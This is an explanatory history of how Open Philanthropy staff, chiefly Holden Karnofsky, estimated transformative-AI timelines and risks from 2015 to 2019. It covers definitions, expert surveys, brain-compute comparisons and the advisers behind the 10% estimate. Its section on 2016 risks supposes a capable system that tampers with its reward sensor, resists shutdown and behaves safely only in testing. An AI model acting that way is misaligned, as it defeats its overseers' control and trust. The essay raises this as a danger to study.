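# How Open Philanthropy's stated AI timelines and risk estimates changed from 2016 to 2025, and how the early ones have held up

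## Whose estimates these are and what they measure

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that has funded work on the dangers of advanced AI since 2015. Its staff have also published estimates of when such AI might arrive. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more. Over the following decade he and his colleagues published further forecasts, some with midpoints around the middle of the century, and separate estimates of how likely advanced AI is to lead to catastrophe. A person can revise either kind of estimate without changing the other.

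Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Berger (2024), its present chief executive, credits him in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* with launching GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. The main funder has been Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017. Karnofsky was its chief executive and later co-chief executive (Carnegie Endowment, *Holden Karnofsky*). He helped to run it through July 2023, left in April 2024 for Carnegie, a foreign-policy think tank, and joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025. On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. In its announcement,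 Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had guided over $4 billion of giving by Tuna and Moskovitz, and attributed the new name largely to its growing work with other donors, who supplied more than $100 million in 2024.

### Signed work and the missing institutional view

Nearly everything in the record is attributed to a named person. The record includes blog posts by Karnofsky, long reports by research staff such as Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, and many podcast interviews. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy published a reading list of the main items, *Key writings on AI development from Open Philanthropy staff*, and warned readers not to treat them as an institutional view on AI. "No such view exists," it wrote, adding that its programme staff and grantees often disagree.

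Earlier wording was less absolute. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), her report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the work was unfinished, was her own, and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. When she released the draft, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked people not to circulate the key graphics widely because the conclusions did not reflect that view "yet". Either she thought an institutional view on timelines might form later, or one already existed and had not incorporated her results. In April 2024, six months before the reading list appeared, Berger also wrote of "institutional views" and named Karnofsky as the person who had done most to establish them. Berger's examples mostly concern how to choose causes and make grants, though, so he did not contradict the later denial about AI.

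That denial is believable if it means that nobody on the staff had to accept a particular number, but the documents differ in standing. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) comes closest to a house position. Karnofsky ran the organisation, put "our views" in the title, and wrote the post as background to a decision to make AI risk a major priority that year. He wrote that AI would probably still have been a focus area without the forecast, but that the forecast was important to ranking it as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to.

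Even so, the post defines transformative AI in the first person plural but gives the probability in the singular: "I believe the probability to be at least 10%". The advice to act as though that figure were right is also Karnofsky's own judgement. The estimate was one senior person's belief, and the organisation then acted on it.

Three years later, Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote as "we (Open Philanthropy)" instead of in the singular, and restated the claim of at least a 10% chance by 2036 as something "we think". Cotra also used the plural in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview for Daniel Filan's podcast (Filan, 2021). She said that before her report, Open Philanthropy had been "interim betting on" a plausible case for arrival within ten to twenty years. She called a probability of "tens of percent" over that span the biggest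 threshold for its decisions. If the organisation believed this threshold was met, it would put more money into AI relative to other existential risks, and could bet on particular institutions and techniques. If it had found no plausible story for arrival within thirty years, it would have cared more about slow investments, such as work with high-school students.

The 10% figure is therefore the one that can best be described as the organisation's own. Open Philanthropy employed people to do the research in Cotra's report and the ones that followed, but it did not adopt the reports' conclusions as policy. In December 2025, people still disagreed about how much particular reports had influenced its spending. The only report on the 2024 reading list without a named author dates from 2015, and Open Philanthropy describes it there as a brief first look that the 2016 post supersedes.

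### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky gave two definitions in 2016. On the short one, transformative AI is AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He conceded that this leaves a great deal of room for judgement, and added a more detailed definition, which AI satisfies by meeting any one of these conditions:

- AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that people eventually come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
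- AI systems could perform, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of total world wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Neither definition strictly implies the other. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too, and he used the detailed one to make predictions, which affects how to judge them later. The condition about jobs concerns what AI is able to do, so AI could meet it while most people were still working. "Unaided" also describes how able the systems must be, since Karnofsky expected that scientists might well keep working alongside them and get further that way. The condition about scientists also depends on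 what people *eventually* credit, so nobody could be sure that AI had met it until well after the event.

Karnofsky intended "transformative AI" to be a looser term than existing ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys of researchers, means AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Any of these would probably meet the condition about jobs. But Karnofsky also wanted to count a system that could transform the world by reading the scientific literature, producing hypotheses and designing experiments, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. His forecast relied on this breadth, because he saw many possible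 routes to transformative AI, some of which didn't require replicating most of what a brain does.

The word "transformative" misled people in the other direction because it sounded too small. Muehlhauser found that most newcomers misunderstood the definition. He thought this was partly because people talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", usually meaning something much more modest. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these charts, the change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

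Cotra's 2020 report defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at some 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever that was profitable. In the interview with Filan, she said an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. The two versions agree only roughly, since an economy growing 20% a year doubles in just under four years, and doubling in two and a half years requires growth of about 32% a year. Davidson, in a 2021 post that Coefficient Giving still hosts, calls growth of 30% a year "explosive growth".

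Cotra described her concept as slightly broader than AGI, in keeping with the intention of 2016, but she moved the boundary. A surveillance technology that transformed politics worldwide without affecting growth might qualify under Karnofsky's detailed definition but would not meet Cotra's. Karnofsky later wrote more loosely of AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he focused on a narrower case he called PASTA, meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Davidson's 2023 work on the speed of the transition, also published by Open Philanthropy, uses AGI, meaning AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A stricter condition can't be met before a looser one, so a forecaster who gives a date for transformative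 AI and another who gives a later date for AGI may not disagree.

### A probability by a date, and a median

The statements in the record give either the probability that transformative AI will exist by a certain year or a median, which is the year by which the forecaster puts that probability at 50%. Both can be read from the same probability distribution over dates, which people in this field call a timeline. The figures below are invented examples for a forecaster writing in 2016.

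| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2026 | 2% | 2% |
| 2027–2036 | 8% | 10% |
| 2037–2050 | 40% | 50% |
| 2051–2100 | 30% | 80% |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | – |

A forecaster can consistently give transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a median arrival date of 2050. The median is the year by which they give it a 50% chance, not the year in which they expect it. The 40 points between 2037 and 2050 come to about three points a year, so even in the most likely stretch, arrival in any particular year is unlikely. If 2036 passes without transformative AI, that doesn't refute the forecaster, who gave that outcome a 90% chance. Arrival in 2030 wouldn't refute them either, though a rival who had put 40% on the years before 2036 would deserve more credit.

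Karnofsky gave a floor, which is a weaker claim than a point estimate in such a table. He was fairly but not highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at a probability of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. He published no median with it, so his statement is also consistent with a best estimate of 30%.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's best guess in 2020 as 18% by 2036, with a median of 2050. Her 18% is compatible with Karnofsky's estimate of at least 10% by 2036, the one date they both addressed. The fourteen years between his 2036 and her 2050 are no evidence that anyone's timeline had lengthened, because 2036 was not his median.

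### Affordable, developed, in use

The remaining ambiguity is which event the date refers to. Suppose, again with invented years, that in 2040 a company can first afford the computation needed to train a transformative system, that by 2043 it has one working, and that in 2050 the world economy is growing at 20% a year. Any of these events could be called "the arrival of transformative AI".

Cotra's model estimates the first of them. She asked how much computation it would take to train a single model that, copied and deployed everywhere, would set off the transition, and then when a developer could afford that much. Computation can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and its price can be tracked, so affordability is far easier to forecast than invention. She used the date of affordability as a proxy for the date of development, but told Filan that development could come sooner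 or later than that. Developers might find a cheaper route, such as a collection of specialised models that together do what no single one can, or they might have the money but lack the data or the training environments. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of her report, she thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, since bottlenecks such as regulation take time to clear, and too low for the distant future, since researchers would probably have found some quite different path by then.

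A working system would not transform the economy until firms adopted it and governments allowed its use. Cotra's definition excludes these delays because it is based on how fast the economy would grow if people used the software wherever it was profitable, so a system could qualify while measured growth barely changed. Muehlhauser addressed the same gap in a footnote. He wrote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily think an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution would have been *realised* within the forecast period, only that there was a decent chance developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" such an impact. He compared this to 1810, when the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may already have been assured although most of it had yet to happen. On that reading, the 2016 forecast is about whether a sufficiently able system will be developed, and slow economic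 growth in 2036 would not by itself show that none existed.

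## 2015-2016: how the ten percent estimate was reached

Open Philanthropy decided to work on AI before it had its own estimate of when transformative AI might arrive. It named risks from artificial intelligence as a priority in March 2015, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), and by that August it had granted $1,186,000 to the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy's 2015 cause report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives no probability from the organisation's own staff. They wrote that it seemed plausible that "some time this century" people would build systems able to do many or even all human cognitive tasks efficiently, and that confident forecasts were difficult or impossible. For more specific timing, they cited a survey in which many AI researchers gave a substantial chance that machines would be able to do most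 human jobs within 10 to 40 years, but they had not vetted the answers and thought it would be hard to do so.

Timing already mattered to the case for funding, though. The staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. If so, other people might do the most important work later, when the dangers were closer and easier to understand, and money spent in 2015 might prove redundant. But a mature research field takes years to build, and many of the survey's respondents had given such machines a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Open Philanthropy listed among its open questions whether it could get a better sense of how imminent advanced AI was. Karnofsky took up that question in his post of 6 May 2016.

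### The claim and its robustness

Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He considered that estimate moderately robust, and considered a lower bound of 1% highly robust.

Robustness here means how well a probability would stand up to more research. Someone who has never seen a particular coin and someone who has tossed it ten thousand times may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but a few hundred more tosses could easily change the first person's estimate and would hardly change the second's. Karnofsky expected his estimate to stay at or above 1% even if a maximally thorough investigation went badly for his view. He also thought it very unlikely that his best guess could fall below 10% without a great deal more research or new information, and he expected that to take at least six to twelve months.

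He had seen no data or arguments that should make anyone confident about timelines, and he wrote that estimating the likelihood at all might be "an entirely futile exercise". He defended the 10% estimate by saying that he had looked hard and found no good reason to go lower.

### Surveys of researchers

Karnofsky put expert surveys first because he thought many readers would expect them to be the most useful evidence, but he gave them much less weight than the technical arguments that followed.

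Some prominent researchers had said publicly that dangerous AI was very far off. Andrew Ng, for example, had compared working on the problem to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might well be right about certain forms of advanced AI, but he hadn't found a systematic argument for the view. He preferred surveys to brief public remarks, but most of the surveys had serious flaws. He relied on Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy researcher who had reviewed them, to pick the most useful one.

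The philosophers Müller and Bostrom reported that survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), after releasing a shorter version in 2014. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups, including people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI able to do most human jobs. Karnofsky used only the answers of the most-cited authors, 29 of whom replied.

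| Probability of high-level machine intelligence | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The means are later because respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a few very distant answers raise an average substantially. Both 10% dates fall within twenty years of 2016. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the looser term, so its 10% date should be earlier still.

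The median date is well before 2036, which supports his estimate, but the mean is only two years before it. With 29 answers and a standard deviation of 33 years, the mean has a standard error of about six years, so a slightly different set of respondents could easily have put it after 2036. Müller and Bostrom also left anyone who answered "never" out of their averages. That makes little difference to the 10% date, for which only 2 of the 170 respondents in all four groups gave that answer, but 28 gave it for the 90% date.

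*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects to the sample because only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts, while the largest group, with 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. Karnofsky's choice of group avoids this problem, but his sample is very small. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni sent his own survey to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. His question was different enough to make comparison difficult, but the 2017 paper finds the two sets of answers similar if one treats his question as asking about a 90% probability.

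Karnofsky's main doubt was that he believed most respondents were guessing off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts they could investigate. He also worried that their dates might be too early, because people who choose to think about such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI and too optimistic about fields other than their own. But the dates might also be too late if respondents were projecting past progress forward without allowing for how fast the field was growing. Since 2010, companies and donors had set up several large laboratories, including DeepMind, which Google bought for $500 million, and OpenAI, whose funders had committed $1 billion. He added that a few general methods might prove sufficient, and a survey would give the people working on them no extra weight. He thought the problems in both directions were serious enough to weaken the case for relying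 on the data.

Muehlhauser (2015) had raised another difficulty in *What do we know about AI timelines?* People with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems to need a visible path and anything later seems overconfident. He looked at a chart of past forecasts made by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, and judged by eye that the median predicted date had moved about a year later for every year that passed. If respondents were guessing in this way, their answers of 2024 or 2034 mostly depended on the year they were asked.

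### Computers and the brain

The other obvious approach was to extrapolate a trend, usually in computing power. A forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain performs, projects the falling price of computation, and finds the year a comparable machine becomes affordable. Muehlhauser collected several such estimates from AI Impacts. One method, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that computing power equivalent to a brain was already available for about $3 an hour. Another, which drew on a workshop about whole brain emulation, gave dates between 2027 and 2055 for AI that could compete with a person earning $100 an hour. A third estimate ran from 2042 to 2087.

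Muehlhauser placed very little weight on any of these extrapolations. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. As an example, he said that computers had probably matched the honeybee's brain in raw power for some time, yet nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could find its own energy and build a home in the wild. The rough agreement between the extrapolations and the surveys was also weak evidence, since the well-known projections by Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil may have influenced the experts who answered.

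Karnofsky concluded from this work that computers might already have matched the brain's processing power and, if not, had a reasonable chance of doing so within twenty years. He agreed that this revealed little about what AI would be able to do, and he used the comparison mainly as a check. If it had shown that such computers were clearly still several decades away, he would have thought about the question quite differently. Cotra later centred her 2020 report on a much more elaborate version of the comparison.

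At the end of his review, Muehlhauser wrote that people knew "very little" about the timing of high-level machine intelligence. His 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. He didn't say how he divided the other 30%. He probably put less than half of it on the first ten years, because he confidently predicted no such machine in that time. An even split would have put 15% there, which is more than Karnofsky's minimum for twenty years.

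### A few broad methods

Karnofsky based most of his case on detailed discussions with three technical advisers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei and Olah then worked at Google Brain, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. Matthews recalls in *The AI people have been right a lot* that Amodei now runs Anthropic, which Olah co-founded. In 2016 all three were early in their careers, and Karnofsky described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample of researchers.

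Their discussions centred on how many separate discoveries transformative AI would need. Karnofsky distinguished intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that carry them out. Many people he had spoken to assumed that each function needs its own algorithm. On that view, a machine scientist might need one method for reading papers, another for spotting important questions and another for designing experiments. Progress would then be slow, because it would require many specialised insights. Others suspected that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms for all these functions. If they were right, a few general methods could bring rapid progress on a wide range of tasks at once.

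He thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either picture, and with a range of positions between them. Much past progress in AI had been specialised. Recent results from deep learning, which uses large neural networks to fit complex models to data, pointed more towards general methods. He cited an overview by his colleague Daniel Dewey, who had listed advances that the technical advisers thought had impressed or surprised academic researchers:

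- In the ImageNet contest, where programs label photographs, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015. An error here means that the correct label was missing from the program's five best guesses. A trained human scored 5.1%. Deep learning brought an improvement of 9.4 percentage points in 2012 alone, when about three a year was typical.
- On a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, transcription error fell from about 24% to 16% in 2011, when researchers switched to deep neural networks, and to about 8% by 2015. Late that year a system called Deep Speech 2 beat trained humans on three of four transcription tasks.
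- AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, won eight of ten games against a professional in October 2015. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five.
- Researchers were applying deep learning to many new tasks, including Atari games, image description and translation. On most of these it had not reached human performance, though one system played many Atari games at a human-like level without special tuning for each.

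The overview left out self-driving cars and IBM Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* because researchers had found them less impressive than the public had. Karnofsky also noted that people could debate whether AlphaGo's win was surprising, given how much money and hardware had gone into it.

The same family of methods had transformed image and speech recognition and contributed to a breakthrough in Go, as one would expect if a few broad methods go a long way. But these results are weak evidence of how many further steps independent scientific research would take, because it is very different from labelling photographs or transcribing speech. Karnofsky himself understood that researchers had found it difficult to integrate symbolic and logical reasoning into deep-learning systems.

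He called it a "live possibility" that researchers would reach transformative AI by exploring deep learning further and adding perhaps one to three breakthroughs of similar scope and generality. The estimate rested on this possibility. He argued that nothing known about AI or the brain ruled it out, but he did not claim it was the most likely path. He based his view of its plausibility on what well-informed people thought after long discussion.

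Over several months, the three advisers listed "core open problems" in a document, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do and that researchers had not yet reproduced. They also discussed research that might solve them. Open Philanthropy then held a meeting at its offices with three more early-career researchers, and all six went on refining the document together.

Karnofsky concluded that the list of problems did not seem especially long, although he thought it highly possible that the group had missed many. Extensions of deep learning might solve many of the problems, and some solutions might overlap. None of the problems clearly required many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the brain. Some, such as unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), could still prove hard enough to slow the whole field dramatically. Taken together, the subjective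 views of the people working on the document implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

Karnofsky's ten percent estimate therefore matches the combined judgement of about six people, all early in their careers. The surveys and the comparison with the brain were consistent with it, but by his own account neither could have justified it.

### Past false alarms

In a second review, *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser examined whether AI researchers have always been too optimistic, as a sceptic could argue. He read histories of the field and traced well-known predictions to their sources.

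He found one clear period of excessive optimism, from 1956 to about 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Even then, the hype was less widespread than its reputation suggests. In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed the best-known prediction of all to Minsky, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but he denied having made it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought that adult human-level intelligence was more than fifty years off.

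Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s mostly concerned "expert systems", programs that captured specialist knowledge for narrow commercial tasks. AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior figures warned colleagues against overselling. The available collection of individual forecasts was also a poor basis for generalising about experts, because about 70% of its 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews.

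Karnofsky conceded that Open Philanthropy might well have believed the aggressive forecasts if it had existed in the 1960s. He still thought this one episode was too little evidence to discount researchers' views heavily, beyond the usual allowance for enthusiasm about their own field.

That seems right about the number of false alarms, but one of Muehlhauser's findings fits the argument less well. Karnofsky was relying mainly on people inside the field, and the best early critic of AI was an outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but after reading it he judged Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly answered the criticisms, and had often misrepresented them when they did. Muehlhauser guessed that he would have found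 Dreyfus compelling at the time, but he wasn't sure, and he thought he might have deferred to the experts or never read the report.

He also partly accepted that so extreme a prediction needs unusually strong evidence, but noted that two transitions of this size had already happened within the past 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. The Müller and Bostrom survey also implied a chance of at least 90% within two centuries. Spread evenly, that would be about 9% for every twenty years, so a figure near 10% would need no special justification. However, the omitted "never" answers weaken this step, because they were most common for the 90% date he used.

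### Why this was not a Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky had criticised arguments for working on AI risk that resembled "Pascal's mugging", in which the stakes are so large that even a tiny, made-up probability seems to oblige people to act. He had also argued that being unable to prove the probability is very low does not show that it is reasonably high, so he had to explain why his own 10% was different.

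Part of his answer was that the investigation could have gone the other way. Karnofsky wrote that he could have assigned a much lower probability if there had seemed to be more core open problems, and more varied ones, or if the advisers had given different odds. His thinking would also have changed if surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if computers comparable to the brain had clearly still been decades away. These conditions show that the estimate responded to evidence, but the two most important ones depended on the advisers, who listed the problems and supplied the odds.

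He argued too that 10% is large enough for a person to tell apart from smaller probabilities, and offered two comparisons. Without investigation, he thought, both of these might look about as likely as transformative AI within twenty years, yet he gave each a chance of 5% or less:

- Meat grown from stem cells competes with traditional meat for real-world demand.
- A broad-spectrum and extremely effective cancer drug reaches the market, comparable to Gleevec but effective against many cancers.

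He excluded cases in which AI was a main cause of the advance. The comparisons show that he did not assign 10% to every exciting technology. He could name several difficult steps for stem-cell meat, some of which meant slow experiments and regulatory delays, but he could find no obstacle to AI that clearly required decades. That may mean the path is short, or that researchers understood the problem too poorly to know what stood in the way. An estimate of at least 10% requires giving the first explanation a fair amount of weight.

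The comparisons also mattered because the estimate was meant to help decide where to direct philanthropic money. Karnofsky considered other developments that might transform the world, including cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing and new ways of modifying the human body. He thought few of them were much more likely than transformative AI over the same twenty years. The main exception was pandemics, which Open Philanthropy already worked on. Unexpectedly fast progress in AI might also speed up almost any of the others.

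### How much an outsider could check

Karnofsky did not expect to persuade readers. His view depended on many undocumented conversations, and he said which parts of his argument other people could verify. Anyone could repeat the search for surveys and trends. With expert help, a reader could confirm that deep learning had made major advances and that the question of few methods or many was still open. However, he did not publish the list of core open problems, and he wrote that even with it, a reader would find it very hard to tell whether the advisers had chosen the right ones. The only way he saw to reach his conclusion was to become an expert or form similarly trusting relationships with experts.

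Open Philanthropy had been more open about other parts of its investigation. It had published notes of conversations in 2014 with three senior computer science professors, and it also published notes of a conversation with one of the advisers, as *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015). That conversation, however, was about computer security and whether any of it might need decades of research before advanced AI arrived.

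He defended the small circle partly on practical grounds. Few people had both cutting-edge knowledge and the willingness to spend months on speculative work that would do little for their careers. He would have liked a larger and more varied group, perhaps using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts over several rounds after seeing one another's reasoning, but he thought recruiting one might take years or prove impossible. He had also described his main conclusions to a significant number of other researchers, in confidence and often in a hurry, and saw few signs that they thought his view clearly unreasonable, though that is a low standard for a forecast.

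The bias that worried Muehlhauser in the surveys applies more strongly to the advisers. If people who answer a questionnaire about advanced AI are likely to be enthusiasts, people who volunteer for months of discussion about how to build it are even more likely to be. Those discussions supplied the detailed analysis that the surveys lacked, which is a good reason to give them weight. But Muehlhauser had noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one part of their reasoning on timelines, their overall estimate rarely changed. He suspected that people had never based their estimates on that reasoning, and acknowledged that this might be true of his own. If it was also true of the advisers, their careful list of problems may have had little to do with their 10% estimate.

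Karnofsky gave a minimum probability with no median, which was easier to defend and enough for his purpose, since a funder that would act on a 10% chance doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 15% or 40%. But he gave no individual estimates and didn't indicate how far the advisers disagreed, so the post leaves out much of what the discussions must have produced. Later summaries also dropped his distinction between moderate and high robustness. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes the post simply as presenting arguments for a chance of more than 10% by 2036.

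Open Philanthropy continued to treat the estimate as open to dispute. In its 2019 note on the meaning of "transformative AI", it called the view "very contentious" and did not try to justify it. In the 2016 post, Open Philanthropy had also promised work on how well past long-term predictions about technology had performed. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reported that he had learned little of value from old forecasts of ten years or more, partly because they were often too imprecise to judge.

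## 2016-2019: the first risk statements and the grants made on them

The 10% estimate of 2016 concerned only when transformative AI might arrive. Karnofsky described the risks in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, a companion post Open Philanthropy published the same month. He called his views fairly, though not perfectly, representative of those of the other staff working on AI. He expected AI progress to be good for the world overall, and didn't think the systems of 2016 posed the dangers he described.

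### The dangers named in 2016

Karnofsky's first worry was that an authoritarian government or a terrorist group might misuse AI to develop an enormously powerful technology. He thought the damage could be nearly limitless and perhaps permanent.

He also worried about accidents, among which he included people losing control of AI altogether. Designers might specify a goal that differs from the one they have in mind, or a system might fail to detect that its circumstances have changed. His main example came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A program that plays Atari games gets its reward from the score. A far more capable system acting in the real world could get the maximum reward, and so formally solve the problem its designers had set, by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and then stopping people from switching the system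 off.

Such behaviour might not appear until a system was sophisticated and had plenty of real-world data. The system could therefore seem safe in testing and fail after release. Developers might also mistake bad behaviour for clever behaviour, or neglect precautions because they were racing one another. In the worst case, a highly intelligent system that nobody could check would pursue the wrong goal with access to powerful technologies.

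Karnofsky gave less attention to a third kind of harm, from the widespread use of AI that works as intended. Automation might increase inequality and leave many people with worse jobs. He expected this to happen gradually, with time to respond, and thought it less likely to become a global catastrophe.

He gave no probability of catastrophe. His "rough impression" was that accident risk "does not have a high overall likelihood", given the precautions he expected people to take, but that it might still be likely enough to matter greatly. He had encountered very large differences of opinion and could imagine changing his own view significantly within about a year. "Not high" could mean 1% or 15%, and he didn't say whether he was assuming that transformative AI would arrive. He gave no likelihood for misuse either, so nobody can calculate how far his view of the danger had moved by the time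 his colleagues published numerical estimates.

### The case for making AI a priority

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky based his case for AI's importance on expected value, which weights the size of an outcome by its probability. He thought the stakes were so much higher than in the organisation's work on American policy that AI would still be more important after discounting for, say, a 10% chance of being relevant within twenty years. He put a number only on the timing, though a full calculation would also need the chance that transformative AI goes badly and the amount by which a funder could reduce that chance.

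On neglectedness, Karnofsky pointed out that AI research was large and well funded but few organisations worked on its dangers. Most of these organisations had links to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream machine learning. Elon Musk, the main funder of the Future of Life Institute's research grants, was by then concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He conceded that the big laboratories might end up doing all the useful safety work.

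Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had thought transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away", and had given weight to the argument that by then the methods would be too different for present technical work to help. The forecast weakened this argument, because present work was more likely to be relevant if the technology arrived within twenty years. He had also come to believe that some technical problems were worth studying no matter when it arrived.

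The 10% estimate therefore made the work look more useful as well as more urgent. Karnofsky considered twenty years a short time for a philanthropist, and he repeated that AI would have been a lower-priority focus area without the forecast. In 2016, giving an area priority mainly meant giving it more senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He wasn't sure he would find any very large grants to make that year.

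Karnofsky tried to test the case on AI researchers whom Open Philanthropy did not know well. It asked for 35 conversations, looking especially for sceptics, and had held 25 by the time he wrote. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly sceptical had declined to talk, and most of those they spoke to had not spent much time on the subject. The conversations are better evidence that researchers would tolerate the work than that they shared Karnofsky's view of the danger.

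### From sceptic to advocate

A few years earlier, Karnofsky had been a sceptic. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) summarises how his view changed, and the longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the details. In 2007 he met people who introduced him to the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They were concerned with value alignment, the problem of giving a powerful AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky could see the basic logic, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it, so he inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

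His best guess at the missing counterargument was the difference between tools and agents. An agent acts on its own to achieve a goal, while a tool gives a person information and leaves the decision to them. In a long public critique of MIRI in 2012, he argued that its concerns would be much less pressing if people mostly built tools.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know more people who worked in machine learning. He learned that many of their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the danger. They were uninterested in it, or afraid that talking about it would make them look unserious.

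The reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's views most. He had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly, so he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. But the book attracted a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that value alignment was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico then convinced him that there were no strong hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so the lack of expert endorsements was much weaker evidence against MIRI than he had supposed.

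Progress in AI contributed too. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its answers.

By early 2015 Karnofsky regarded value alignment as a real risk. He significantly changed his mind during that year about how soon transformative AI might arrive, so a shorter timeline can't have first convinced him of the danger. Most of his evidence was about why experts had been silent. It removed a reason to dismiss the risk but gave him little basis for estimating its probability, and he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

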